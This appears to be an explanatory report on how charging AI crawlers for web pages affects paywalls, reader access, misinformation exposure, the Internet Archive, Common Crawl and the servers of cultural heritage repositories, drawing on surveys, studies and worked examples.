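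Peukert warns that the figures only illustrate how the model works. The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that once payments bring in enough new work to keep AI up to date, paying more has no further benefit. The total also leaves out what people gain by reading the original pages, which is a large omission for the open web.

Separate owners can also set prices that add up to too much. Suppose an AI agent needs one page from each of three sites to answer a question. At a total price of zero, people would ask 1,200 such questions, and each extra cent loses 100 of them. A single owner of all three sites would charge 2 cents a page. If the sites have different owners, one of them can earn $3 more by raising its price from 2 cents to 3, but the lost questions cost the other two $4. All three have the same temptation, so they end up here:

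| Sellers | Price per page | Total price | Questions answered | Combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of three sites | 2 cents | 6 cents | 600 | $36 |
| Three separate owners | 3 cents | 9 cents | 300 | $27 |
| Eleven separate owners, if the answer needs eleven pages | 1 cent | 11 cents | 100 | $11 |

Legal scholars call this an anticommons, in which too many people can each block a use. The problem arises only when the agent needs every page. If three sites carry the same fact, the agent can buy the cheapest copy, and competition pushes the price down. Stacked prices are therefore mainly a danger for answers that combine several unique sources, while sites with ordinary news are more likely to be unable to charge much.

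Charges also make it harder to start an AI company. *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) argues that negotiating and auditing licences takes specialist staff and capital that small firms lack, and that exclusive deals can keep important archives from them for years. Peukert expects a few large AI companies to end up buying from a few large publishers.

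Metered pricing removes most of the negotiation, but a charge per fetch is a fixed cost for a company that has to build an index before it has any users. At Cloudflare's minimum price of a tenth of a cent, fetching a billion pages costs $1 million. That comes to a tenth of a cent per answer for an engine that gives a billion answers from the index, but $1 per answer for a start-up that gives a million. A university group would owe $100,000 to fetch 100 million pages once. A charge per use would be fairer to newcomers because they would owe more only as they gave more answers.

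Google can get pages for free because sites need its search traffic. A start-up has no such traffic to offer, so it would have to pay from the beginning.

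## How charges for machines can become paywalls for readers

Cloudflare and TollBit let sites charge software while people read for free. But a site that can't tell people from software may make everyone log in, and one that loses advertising income may start selling subscriptions. People who read through an AI agent may also have to pay the agent's charges.

### Logins for everyone

A site that wants to catch crawlers disguised as readers has to check its readers too. A login lets the site count how many articles each account opens. If it allows each account 50 articles a day, a scraper needs 2,000 accounts to collect 100,000 articles in a day. Email addresses are cheap, so this won't stop a determined scraper, but creating the accounts costs more than fetching open pages.

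Several publishers have added logins, and some give AI as a reason. *Hyperallergic adds paid-only articles and sign-in requirement* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the art magazine Hyperallergic began requiring a free sign-in for most articles in September 2026. Its publisher, Veken Gueyikian, told subscribers that "AI bots scrape our content daily", and also complained of fewer new readers from search and social media and of unreliable advertising. The technology news site 404 Media started asking readers for an email address in January 2024. *We Need Your Email Address* (Koebler, 2024) gives several reasons, including AI "stealing our work", the collapse of social networks and the need to pay journalists.

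Logins can also serve purposes other than keeping bots out. In October 2026 The Verge, another technology site, was about to test a registration wall on some of its readers. Guaglione (2026) reports in *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls* that the site's stated aim was to turn passing visitors into "known members of our audience", whom a publisher can email, study and perhaps show better-targeted advertisements.

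None of these publishers said they added logins to charge crawlers, and 404 Media's email wall went up almost a year and a half before Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl. AI scraping has therefore contributed to some logins, but there is little evidence so far that charging for scraping has. In *Can Archives Remain Open in the Age of AI?*, Martinez (2026) describes how archivists also have to weigh protection from bots against public access.

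Sites that want to stop scrapers may need stricter barriers than those they already use for readers. *Keeping out the Masses* (Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) analyzed Tinypass, a popular paywall service. A site using Tinypass sent its page to the reader's browser along with Tinypass's code. The code looked for signs of an automated browser, identified the reader from details such as installed fonts and plugins, and then hid the article if she had used up her free views. A reader who blocked the code could keep reading, and a scraper that never ran it could presumably still collect the text. To stop the scraper, the site has to withhold the text until the visitor logs in, which also stops readers who used to avoid the paywall by blocking the code.

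A site could make money by inconveniencing its readers, because it can charge AI companies more if its pages are harder to scrape. The site in the earlier break-even example has 700,000 human visits a month, worth one cent each, and 22,600 AI visits. If requiring a login drove away 30% of the human visits, the site would lose $2,100 a month. Its income per AI visit would have to rise by more than nine cents to make up for that, which is unlikely at today's prices. But if AI visits grew to 700,000 a month, a rise of 0.3 cents would be enough. Most sites therefore have little incentive to give up readers for AI income now, but the incentive would grow with AI traffic.

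### Subscriptions in place of advertising

Hyperallergic is also moving toward subscriptions. In 2017 about 98% of its revenue came from an advertising network that Gueyikian had founded, and in 2020 it promised readers that its new membership programme wouldn't lead to a paywall. It now plans to reserve a few in-depth articles each week for members, who pay $80 a year. Only 6% of its readers were paying when it announced the change.

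Other publishers sell subscriptions without putting their websites behind a paywall. In July 2026, the California news site SFGate launched an ad-free app for $4.99 a month (Tobitt, 2026, *SFGate creates paywalled ad-free app as website traffic tumbles*). The app offers extras such as audio versions of top stories, while the website stays free. SFGate has an unusually large number of regular readers who might buy the app, so a site that depends on one-off visitors from search would find this harder to copy.

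More publishers may soon face the same decision. Schrader cites a 2026 report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, in which news organisations expected their search referrals to fall by about 40% over three years.

But paywalls were spreading long before AI answers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found them on 18.75% of US news sites. The median price across all the paywalled sites they priced was $108 a year. They estimated that the number of paywalls had been doubling about every six months since 2015. That rate is probably too high, because they used archived copies of sites that had paywalls to find when each paywall first appeared, and so could miss sites that had tried a paywall and dropped it.

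Publishers are turning to subscriptions because they are losing visits and advertising income, which would happen even if no site charged crawlers. Crawler charges would make subscriptions less necessary if they brought in enough money.

### What paywalls do to readership and income

Studies of earlier paywalls give some idea of how many readers a site loses. They measure the effect of paywalls, not of AI.

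| Where the paywall went up | Change in readership |
|---|---|
| *The Times* of London, with everything locked | Traffic down 90% |
| *The New York Times*, with some free articles each month | Traffic down 5% to 15% after a month |
| One publisher's sites in several local markets | Visits down 51% |
| News outlets in Norway | Demand down 3% to 4% at first, 9% to 11% in the long run |

Papadopoulos and colleagues took the figures for the two *Times* papers from earlier reports. The 51% comes from *Paywalls and the Demand for News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2013), which used a publisher's own field test of paywalls. Younger readers stayed away in much greater numbers than older ones. The Norwegian estimate comes from *Paywalls and the Demand for Online News* (Steen, Skjeret and Wyndham). Page views fell by 25% to 30% on average across US newspapers that adopted paywalls. Most of that fall came within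 two months, and the readers didn't return over the following years.

The share of its audience a site keeps probably depends largely on how much content it locks. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research in which publishers that allowed some free reading kept 58.5% of their audience on average, while those that locked everything kept 15% to 20%. University of Notre Dame's *Subscription required?* describes a study of 209.2 million page views at a major US newspaper, in which most readers who hit even a partial paywall left the site.

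A paywall can make money even if it drives away a large part of the audience. Suppose a site has a million visits a month, each worth one cent in advertising, and a paywall cuts its visits by 30%. The site loses $3,000 a month in advertising, which 375 subscribers paying $8 a month would replace. If it lost 51% of its visits, it would need 638 subscribers. The publisher may be happy to trade 300,000 visits for 375 subscribers, but most of the people who made those visits would lose access to the site.

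A paywall can also help a newspaper sell its print edition. AMA's *Before you put up a paywall read this study* (2019), which summarises research on the *New York Times*, explains that some readers buy the printed paper when the website stops being free. Others find a print subscription more attractive because it includes the website. An online-only site gets neither benefit, so results from the *New York Times* may make paywalls look better than they would be for a small website.

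Paywalls may also affect what a newspaper covers. At 17 regional US papers that adopted them at different times, local news coverage fell slightly afterwards, and it fell more in cities with fewer than 500,000 people.

### Who pays for news

Few people pay for online news, even in rich countries. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 18% of people across 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the past year. The share was 42% in Norway and 20% in the United States.

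*Few Americans pay for news when they encounter paywalls* (Tomasik and Lipka, 2025) reports on a survey of 9,482 US adults in March 2025. Asked what they usually do first at a paywall, 53% said they look for the information elsewhere, 32% said they give up, and only 1% said they pay. Over the previous year, 17% had paid for news, including by donating. The share was 30% in the highest income group and 8% in the lowest.

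People who hadn't paid gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for not paying | Share of non-payers |
|---|---|
| They can find plenty of free news | 49% |
| They aren't interested enough | 32% |
| It costs too much | 10% |
| The news isn't good enough to pay for | 8% |

Price may matter to more people than the 10%, because those who can read the news for free elsewhere have no reason to consider whether they can afford a subscription. If many free sites closed at once, some of the 49% would subscribe and others would find they couldn't afford to.

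This also makes it hard to use the older studies to predict the effect of widespread paywalls. Readers who left one newspaper could usually find another that was free, so the studies may overstate how many readers each site would lose if all its competitors put up paywalls too. They may also understate the harm to readers, who would have fewer free sites to read.

A reader would also have to pay many publishers separately. In a focus group for Pew Research Center's *Few say Americans have a responsibility to pay for news*, one man who liked several writers said, "I can't do $5 for 20 people." In Pew's December 2025 survey, only 8% of US adults thought individuals had a responsibility to pay for news. Advertising was the most popular choice for the main source of funding, at 45%, compared with 11% for subscriptions.

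### Paying through an agent

When a person asks an AI agent to read a page, the site receives a request from software, but the page still has a human reader. A blind reader may use the agent to describe the page aloud. A newspaper subscriber could pay for the same article twice unless the site can connect the agent to her subscription.

Small charges can add up because agents read so many pages. If an agent opens 30 pages to answer a question and pays one cent for each, the answer costs 30 cents. Someone who asks ten such questions a day would run up $90 in a 30-day month. At Cloudflare's minimum price of a tenth of a cent, the total would be $9. The AI company could cover the cost, raise its subscription price, or limit the agent to fewer pages or only free ones.

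When an AI agent skips a page because it costs too much, it creates a paywall that its user never sees. A reader who meets an ordinary paywall knows that the article exists and can decide whether to buy it, but the agent's user may get a worse answer without knowing why. People on expensive AI plans could also get answers from better sources than people on free plans.

Agents could also make some locked pages cheaper to read. Someone who needs one article from a magazine that costs $80 a year might let an agent pay five cents for it, even if she would never have bothered with a service like Blendle.

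There is little evidence yet of either outcome, because Cloudflare's gateway for charging agents is new and its early users mainly sell data and software services. AI companies also don't routinely publish the important evidence, which would be what they charge their users and which pages their agents skip because of the price.

### Reliable pages locked, false ones free

Paywalls could also change the quality of what people read. Papadopoulos and colleagues worry about a "class system" in which people who can't afford subscriptions turn to free sources that are poorly checked or deliberately false. A publisher that wants to spread a false claim has no reason to charge for it. The Pew survey shows that most people look elsewhere or give up when they reach a paywall. It doesn't show whether they end up somewhere less reliable, and many reputable news sites are still free.

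There is a similar imbalance in what sites let AI crawlers read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. The study checked each site's robots.txt file for rules that completely barred any of 63 AI crawlers.

Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the shares were 23% and 4.6%.

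In May 2025, about 52.5% of the reputable sites disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but only 4.8% of the misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sites in the study with a robots.txt file. If GPTBot obeyed every rule, they would make up about 24% of the sites it could still crawl. Both shares depend on how many sites of each kind the researchers included, so they don't describe the whole web, but they show that refusals by reputable sites can raise the proportion of misinformation sites among those a crawler can access.

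The results look different when sites refuse to send the page instead of just asking crawlers to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers and compared the responses with those to an ordinary request:

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Refuse requests from ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
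| Refuse requests from Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Misinformation sites were just as likely as reputable ones to block ClaudeBot. Some sites may not have chosen to, for example because their hosting company blocks it by default. So the large gap between the two groups' robots.txt files mostly reflects what site owners ask of crawlers, and a crawler that ignores those files would find much less difference between the groups.

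Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues say they didn't examine any training data or answers, so their study doesn't show that AI answers have become less accurate because reputable sites block crawlers. AI companies can filter out unreliable sites, use copies they collected earlier and buy licences from reputable publishers. Answer engines also choose which pages to use from their search results, and a site may allow a search crawler while refusing a training crawler.

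The study cites a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28% of responses from 11 leading models contained false information when the questions were based on known false claims. But the audit doesn't show whether blocking contributed to those errors. Researchers could test this by asking an answer engine the same questions with and without access to the sites that block it, and comparing the accuracy of the answers.

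Charging could make the imbalance better or worse. If a reputable site charges AI companies instead of blocking them, any company willing to pay can use its pages again. But any price also gives the company a reason to use a free page instead, even one with false information.

### How machine income could keep pages free

AI companies could replace advertisers in paying to keep web pages free. A website can charge for access by software and let people read for free, just as a museum can charge tour companies and let individuals in for free.

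The site in the earlier example had lost $3,000 a month in advertising. If AI companies paid it that much, it wouldn't need 375 subscribers to make up the loss, and the 700,000 remaining visits could stay free. People who would never pay for news, including most people on low incomes, would benefit the most.

AI companies might also pay for pages that advertising can't support. Suppose a reporter spends a month testing a region's drinking water and publishes the results. If 300 people read the report and each visit earns a cent from advertisements, it makes $3. If AI agents also use it in 50,000 answers and pay five cents each time, it makes another $2,500. Without that money, the report might never exist, so the fair comparison is between a report that people can read for free and no report. Schrader cites a Press Gazette count of more than 2,300 journalism jobs lost in the United States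 and Britain in the first half of 2026, which suggests that a lot of reporting is at risk.

Income from AI companies could be better than advertising in some respects, because a company that pays for facts doesn't need the site to track its readers or keep them scrolling. Most publishers also have reasons to want human readers, who may subscribe, donate, send in tips or recommend the site to friends. Wikimedia Enterprise already makes a profit from large companies while Wikipedia stays free.

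The obvious problem is that AI companies have so far paid most sites little or nothing, which won't cover a month of testing water.

A publisher that wants to make as much money as possible will also charge readers if a paywall increases its income, however much AI companies pay it. Suppose a paywall would cost a site $3,000 in advertising and bring in $4,000 from subscribers. The paywall adds $1,000 whether AI companies pay the site nothing or $10,000. News Corp receives large sums from OpenAI, and its *Wall Street Journal* still charges readers.

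Payments from AI companies are therefore most likely to keep pages free at sites whose owners want to offer free access but are struggling to afford it. These owners include non-profits, hobbyists and some commercial publishers. SFGate's editor says free journalism is "hugely important", and Hyperallergic once described free access as part of its mission. The payments could also save a site that would otherwise close. At other sites, keeping pages free may require a condition on the payments, or rules like those Creative Commons has proposed for these systems.

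### How to tell which effect is stronger

A simple comparison of sites that charge crawlers with sites that don't would be misleading, because a site that is losing readers quickly has more reason to try both crawler charges and a paywall. The charges would appear to cause paywalls even if they had no effect.

Cloudflare could run a much better test because it is still deciding which sites to admit to Pay Per Crawl. Suppose 1,000 similar sites apply, and Cloudflare admits 500 at random and asks the others to wait a year. At the start and end of that year, researchers could check what share of each site's articles can be read in full in a browser with no accounts or saved data. If the share began at 80% in both groups and fell to 75% for the sites that charged and 65% for those that waited, charging would have helped to keep articles open, whereas if the final figures were reversed, it would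 have helped to close them.

The researchers would also need to count new articles, because a site could keep everything free but publish half as much. They should record whether each new barrier is a login or a paywall. More login requirements at the sites that charge AI companies would suggest that those sites were trying to catch disguised crawlers. Fewer paywalls there would suggest that the AI income was replacing lost advertising revenue.

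The test would work only if AI companies paid meaningful amounts. If most sites earned $20 a month, we would expect no difference in subscriptions, and we couldn't infer from that result what would happen at $3,000. If Cloudflare or TollBit gave researchers each site's earnings, the researchers could check whether sites that earned more also kept more pages open.

Without such an experiment, researchers could use archived pages to find out when each site added a barrier, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did. That will become harder if sites also block the crawlers that archive pages.

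## Archives, research and cultural heritage

Barriers meant for AI companies also affect archives and researchers, because a site may be able to tell that a visitor is software but not what the software is for. Suppose an AI company, an archive and a student each send a program to fetch the same newspaper article. The three requests may differ only in the name each program gives, which could be false. Refusing all bots would exclude all three, while charging all bots might exclude only the archive and the student, who have no budget for per-page fees.

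The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved more than a trillion web pages since 1996 and lets people read them for free. At Cloudflare's minimum price of a tenth of a cent, a trillion fetches would cost $1 billion. Research can be expensive too. A student studying how often newspapers quietly change their stories might check 5,000 articles every hour for a week. Those 840,000 fetches would cost $840 at the minimum price and $8,400 at one cent each.

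A site owner who uses Pay Per Crawl can let a particular crawler in for free but must know it exists, and a student's program is unlikely to be on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Creative Commons' *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* warns that indiscriminate charging could shut out researchers, educators, non-profits and heritage institutions. Some proposals would exempt these groups.

So far, sites have mostly shut out archive crawlers by blocking them rather than charging them. But charging for access gives a publisher a reason to block archives, because they could offer free copies of what it wants to sell.

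### Publishers and the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine shows web pages as they appeared on past dates. In 2025 Reddit announced it would stop the Archive from saving its forums. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, Reddit was selling that content to AI companies and feared they could take it from the Wayback Machine instead.

Several news publishers have also limited the Archive's access. Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, collected most of their explanations in the table. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) gives the *Baltimore Banner*'s reason, and the Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* quotes the *Atlantic*'s chief executive.

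| Publisher | What it did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Blocked the Archive's crawlers | AI companies can read its articles in the Wayback Machine without permission |
| *The Guardian* | Kept its articles, but not its homepages, out of the Wayback Machine's page lookup and the Archive's APIs | AI companies could use the APIs to take articles in bulk |
| USA Today Co. | Disallowed the crawlers in its newspapers' robots.txt files | Protecting its intellectual property |
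| *The Atlantic* | Blocked the Wayback Machine | Archived articles would reach both large AI companies and smaller developers |
| *The Baltimore Banner* | Blocked the crawlers | Chatbots might cite its work improperly |

The *Financial Times* blocks every bot, including the Internet Archive's, from its paywalled articles, which are most of what it publishes, so usually only its free articles reach the Wayback Machine, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

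Publishers worry about archived copies partly because a robots.txt file covers only the site it sits on. If a newspaper disallows OpenAI's GPTBot, the bot could still fetch the Internet Archive's copy of an article without breaking the newspaper's rule. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, points out that neither the Archive nor AI scrapers apply the original site's rules to archived copies.

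In January 2026, Deck and Tameez found that 241 of 1,167 news sites disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive in their robots.txt files. By May, the count had risen to 382, including 342 local news sites (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*). Not all of the 141 additions were new refusals, because they had also added sites and crawler names to their check. The Archive says it doesn't use one of the crawlers on their list, which publishers disallow because they believe it does.

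USA Today Co. owned 87% of the 241 sites that disallowed a crawler in January but only 18% of the full list, according to Nieman Lab's original article, which Techdirt quotes. Both percentages come to about 210 sites, so nearly all of the company's sites disallowed a crawler, compared with about 3% of the others. The May article puts the company's share at about 80%, which would raise the figure for the others to 5%. The practice has since spread to other chains, and by May the sites included papers owned by five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States.

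### Whether AI companies use the archived copies

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine, and the *Guardian* describes its limits on the Archive as a precaution. But a *New York Times* spokesperson said AI companies were using the paper's content from the Archive, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

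Indirect evidence supports the publishers' fear. The Next Web cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training datasets. That same year, a bot trying to copy text from the Archive's scanned documents briefly interrupted the whole service (Amell, 2025). The Archive didn't say that an AI company was responsible, and the bot targeted scanned documents, not saved news pages. But the incident shows that someone was willing to take material from the Archive in bulk.

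Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He says the Internet Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages, monitors its traffic and responds to new scraping methods. Its terms allow use of the collections only for scholarship and research.

"Unfounded" is too strong, because scrapers have beaten similar limits elsewhere by spreading their requests over thousands of addresses. But blocking the Archive may not protect a publisher much, because a scraper that can pass for a reader can take the article from the newspaper's own site. The block works best against the Archive itself, because the Archive usually respects a publisher's refusal, and it was already the visitor least likely to cause trouble.

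A publisher can still have good reason to block. Blocking protects content it hopes to sell a little better, while most of the harm falls on future readers and historians who will never be its customers. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, said in reactions collected by Nieman Lab that the blocking "absolutely sucks" but is "also rational". The blocking may not all be due to AI. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that AI had set off the latest round of a very old fight between the Archive and copyright owners.

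A Techdirt reader suggested that publishers give the Archive a private feed of their articles, which it could store immediately and open to the public years later. Historians would have a complete record and AI companies wouldn't get fresh copies, but a journalist couldn't use the feed to check how a story read last week.

### What is lost when a page goes unsaved

News sites sometimes change or remove articles without telling readers. The digital rights group EFF says archived pages are often the only reliable record of what a site originally published. Suppose a local paper reports that the mayor learned about a contaminated well in March, and later changes "March" to "May" without a note. Archived copies from before and after the edit would prove the change. Without them, a reporter might have only a screenshot, which the paper could dispute.

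Courts have accepted archived pages as evidence, and journalists have used them to show that government agencies changed official statements. An archived copy is useful in a dispute because an organisation with no stake in the outcome saved it and recorded the date.

The Archive says more than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on the Wayback Machine. Some of its users work for publishers that now block it. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the *New York Times* telling him that staff had found material on the Wayback Machine that they couldn't find in the paper's own archives.

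Archived pages are especially valuable where local papers have closed. B.J. Mendelson, who edits the newsletter *The Monroe Gazette* in an area of New York State with little local news, wrote in a petition that the work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Archive's copies of defunct papers. More than 2,100 US newspapers have closed since 2004, according to Techdirt. After a paper closes, its website may disappear, and there may be nobody left to give an archive permission to copy it.

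The Wayback Machine's coverage was far from complete even before publishers began blocking it. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and that about a quarter of pages sampled from the whole decade had disappeared. The Internet Archive says its data scientist Sawood Alam found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages.

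News may be better preserved than the average web page. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved in the Wayback Machine, according to The Next Web. Publishers' archives and commercial databases also keep many articles, though readers often have to pay for them and may find only the final version. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, told Deck and Tameez that there may be workarounds for now, but that blocking weakens the record in the long run. Even if a publisher later lets the Archive back in, the Archive can't recover the earlier versions of the site that it missed.

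### Common Crawl

Common Crawl collects billions of web pages and lets anyone download them in bulk, so researchers who can't afford to crawl the web themselves can still study it. Pew, for example, used a sample of pages from Common Crawl to measure how many had disappeared.

Publishers have a stronger case against Common Crawl than against the Wayback Machine, because Common Crawl's purpose is bulk downloading and AI companies have trained models on its data for years. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's collection included paywalled articles from major publishers, and that articles remained there after publishers asked for their removal. Common Crawl denied that its crawler went behind paywalls. The collection could still have included paywalled articles, because some paywalls, like Tinypass, hide an article only after the site has sent it, so a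 crawler can receive the text without bypassing anything.

Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, told Nieman Lab that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive are widely considered the "good guys", but that "the bad guys" such as OpenAI use them. Many sites already refuse Common Crawl's crawler, as the IPTC's figures showed.

Sites that refuse Common Crawl may hurt researchers more than the AI companies they want to keep out. OpenAI and Google have their own crawlers and can buy licences. A university group that relies on Common Crawl would have to crawl those sites itself, perhaps paying per page, or leave them out of its study.

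### Museums, libraries and research repositories

For museums and libraries, crawlers are mainly a practical problem, because they can overload the servers that hold digital collections. The best-known evidence comes from two surveys from April 2025. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports the results of one by the GLAM-E Lab, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. In the other, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which maintain online collections of research papers and data.

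| | GLAM-E Lab | COAR |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 43 | 66 |
| Share affected | 39 had seen more traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots | More than 90% had encountered aggressive bots |
| Typical pattern | Short bursts, sometimes causing outages | Often more than once a week, with slowdowns and outages |
| Response | 32 were taking measures against bots | Rate limits, firewalls, robots.txt rules and shared lists of approved visitors |

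We can't estimate from either survey what share of all institutions have the problem. The GLAM-E Lab sent its questions to mailing lists, and Weinberg says that people with bot trouble were probably more likely to answer. The 27 institutions that blamed bots were 63% of those that replied, but if 1,000 institutions saw the survey, they would be only 2.7% of that group. The COAR responses also came mostly from richer regions, with 44 of the 66 from Europe, Canada and the United States and only two from Africa (Shearer and Walk, 2025, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*).

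It is also hard to know how many of the bots were run for AI companies. The GLAM-E Lab asked about "bot traffic" in general, and many institutions had never counted bots before. Weinberg calls attributing the traffic "more art than science". Some respondents had noticed bots but no harm from them.

One collection that normally had about 500 visits a day got around 10,000 roughly once a month. At another institution, bots pushed a server from under 25% of its capacity to 100% within minutes. When staff restarted it, the load immediately returned to 100% because the bots were still coming. The bots left about half an hour after they had arrived. The University of North Carolina's library had about 15 searches combining the terms "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, then 11,329 on 4 December alone, from thousands of addresses.

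Bots also distort the visitor counts that institutions use to justify their funding. One respondent reported a million visits in March 2025, then cut the figure to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web Traffic, AI Bots and Open Data* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring how many people use the Centre's data.

### Defences that stop welcome visitors

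Many institutions have found that they can't block bots without also blocking other visitors. Some of the GLAM-E Lab's respondents blocked all traffic from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil, including human visitors. At another collection, Cloudflare's bot protection wrongly identified a school's traffic as coming from a bot. The collection couldn't make an exception for the school's address and had to tell the school to contact Cloudflare.

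Research repositories also need some bots. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* explains that people mainly discover a repository's contents through search engines and aggregators, which combine records from many collections. A repository that blocks all bots therefore makes its papers harder to find. COAR (2025) warned in April that institutions were already accidentally blocking aggregators, indexing services and directories.

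Blocking can shut out an archive without anyone objecting to archiving, even when the publisher wants people to read its work for free. Amell quotes the software developer Eric Hellman, who wrote in 2025 that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a leading open-access publisher.

COAR later published a website comparing defences and how well they work. It concluded that there is no "silver bullet", according to Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots*. The problem has continued since the surveys, and in June 2026 OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, started a working group on it (OpenAIRE, *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories*, 2026).

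### Why these institutions find it hard to charge

A newspaper can decide to restrict access to its articles, but many libraries and museums exist to make their collections available. Some have a legal duty to do so, and research funders often require the projects they pay for to share results for free. Academic and non-profit institutions have to pay for the servers that hold their research data, but EDUCAUSE's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2026) says that most of them have to make the data available at no cost to users.

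Respondents to the GLAM-E Lab survey knew that a login would keep out many bots, but most were reluctant to require one because even a free account would be a barrier to the people they wanted to reach. Some also have partners who build on their collections with automated systems that can't log in. Respondents were more willing to consider logins for sensitive material, such as Indigenous artefacts.

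Many of the works held by archives and museums are in the public domain, meaning that copyright has expired or never applied. A museum can't use copyright to demand a royalty for a map from 1650. In the European Union, photographing the map doesn't change this, because under Article 14 of the 2019 copyright directive a faithful copy of a public-domain work of visual art gets no new copyright. The museum may still be able to charge for delivering the file, as Wikimedia Enterprise does with text that anyone may reuse.

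For researchers, it matters a great deal which kind of charge an institution chooses. The Canadian Research Knowledge Network looks after 65 million images of Canadian historical documents. If each file is 2 megabytes and bandwidth costs $0.05 per gigabyte, as in the earlier examples, the charges would be:

| Who is downloading | Bandwidth charge | One cent per image |
|---|---|---|
| A company copying all 65 million images | $6,500 | $650,000 |
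| A historian copying 5,000 images | $0.50 | $50 |

The historian could afford either charge, but a research team that wanted the whole collection could probably afford only the one for bandwidth. But that charge wouldn't cover staff time or extra servers. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had already raised its fees by 10%.

Some institutions are considering an API through which bots could collect data more cheaply. One respondent rejected the idea, suspecting that AI companies would want the pages as people see them and would keep scraping the website, leaving the institution to pay for both the API and the scraping. Institutions that buy more servers instead may resent having to. TCDL's *Battlebots for Repositories* (2026) reports that librarians at a discussion that year asked whether they were "just subsidizing big tech".

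### Research that depends on crawling

Researchers use crawlers for many purposes besides training AI. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble of EFF lists finding security flaws, investigating discrimination and reporting the news among these purposes. Someone checking whether a rental site shows different homes to different people has to collect thousands of pages, and the site's owner may not want to help.

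*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of new restrictions. It examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three large AI training datasets. One of the datasets was C4, which Google made from a Common Crawl snapshot. Within a year, robots.txt rules had put off limits about 5% of C4's text and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

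The difference between 5% and 28% matters for research as well as for AI. C4 contains many small, neglected sites whose owners may never look at their robots.txt files. Sites that people maintain and read are more likely to refuse crawling, so a sample of what remains crawlable would contain too many abandoned pages.

Later studies suggest that restrictions continued to grow, at least for news. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites disallowing AI crawlers more than doubled between late 2023 and mid-2025. We can't treat this increase as a continuation of the trend in *Consent in Crisis*, though, because that study covered the sources of training datasets.

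These figures are also an imperfect measure of how much access academics have lost. They may overstate the effect on research, because a rule that names GPTBot doesn't apply to a student's crawler. But they also miss sites whose servers or content delivery networks block unfamiliar software without listing the restriction in robots.txt. A researcher would get a better estimate by requesting the same pages each month from an ordinary university computer and recording how many requests succeeded.

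Creative Commons worries that badly designed charging systems could interfere with legal exceptions, such as the EU's for research organisations. An exception lets a researcher copy a page she can lawfully access, but the site's server may not identify her as a researcher and may refuse to send it.

### What may drop out of the record

The clearest evidence of a gap in the archived record comes from American local news. Of the 382 sites that Deck and Tameez found, 93% were in the United States and 342 were local. These local papers may be the only source for a school board vote or a small-town trial, and many belong to chains that have blocked the Archive across all their titles. Reddit is another large loss because its forums record how ordinary people discussed events at the time.

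Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, fears that future historians will be able to read conspiracy sites from 2025 but not the *New York Times*. In a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, reputable sites were far more likely than misinformation sites to disallow AI crawlers, which seems to support him, but a site can refuse those crawlers and still let the Internet Archive in. As of January 2026, almost none of the news sites on Nieman Lab's list, apart from those owned by USA Today Co., had any robots.txt rules to keep the Archive out. Masnick's prediction is plausible for the publishers that have blocked the Archive, but there isn't yet good evidence that it holds for the archived web as a whole.

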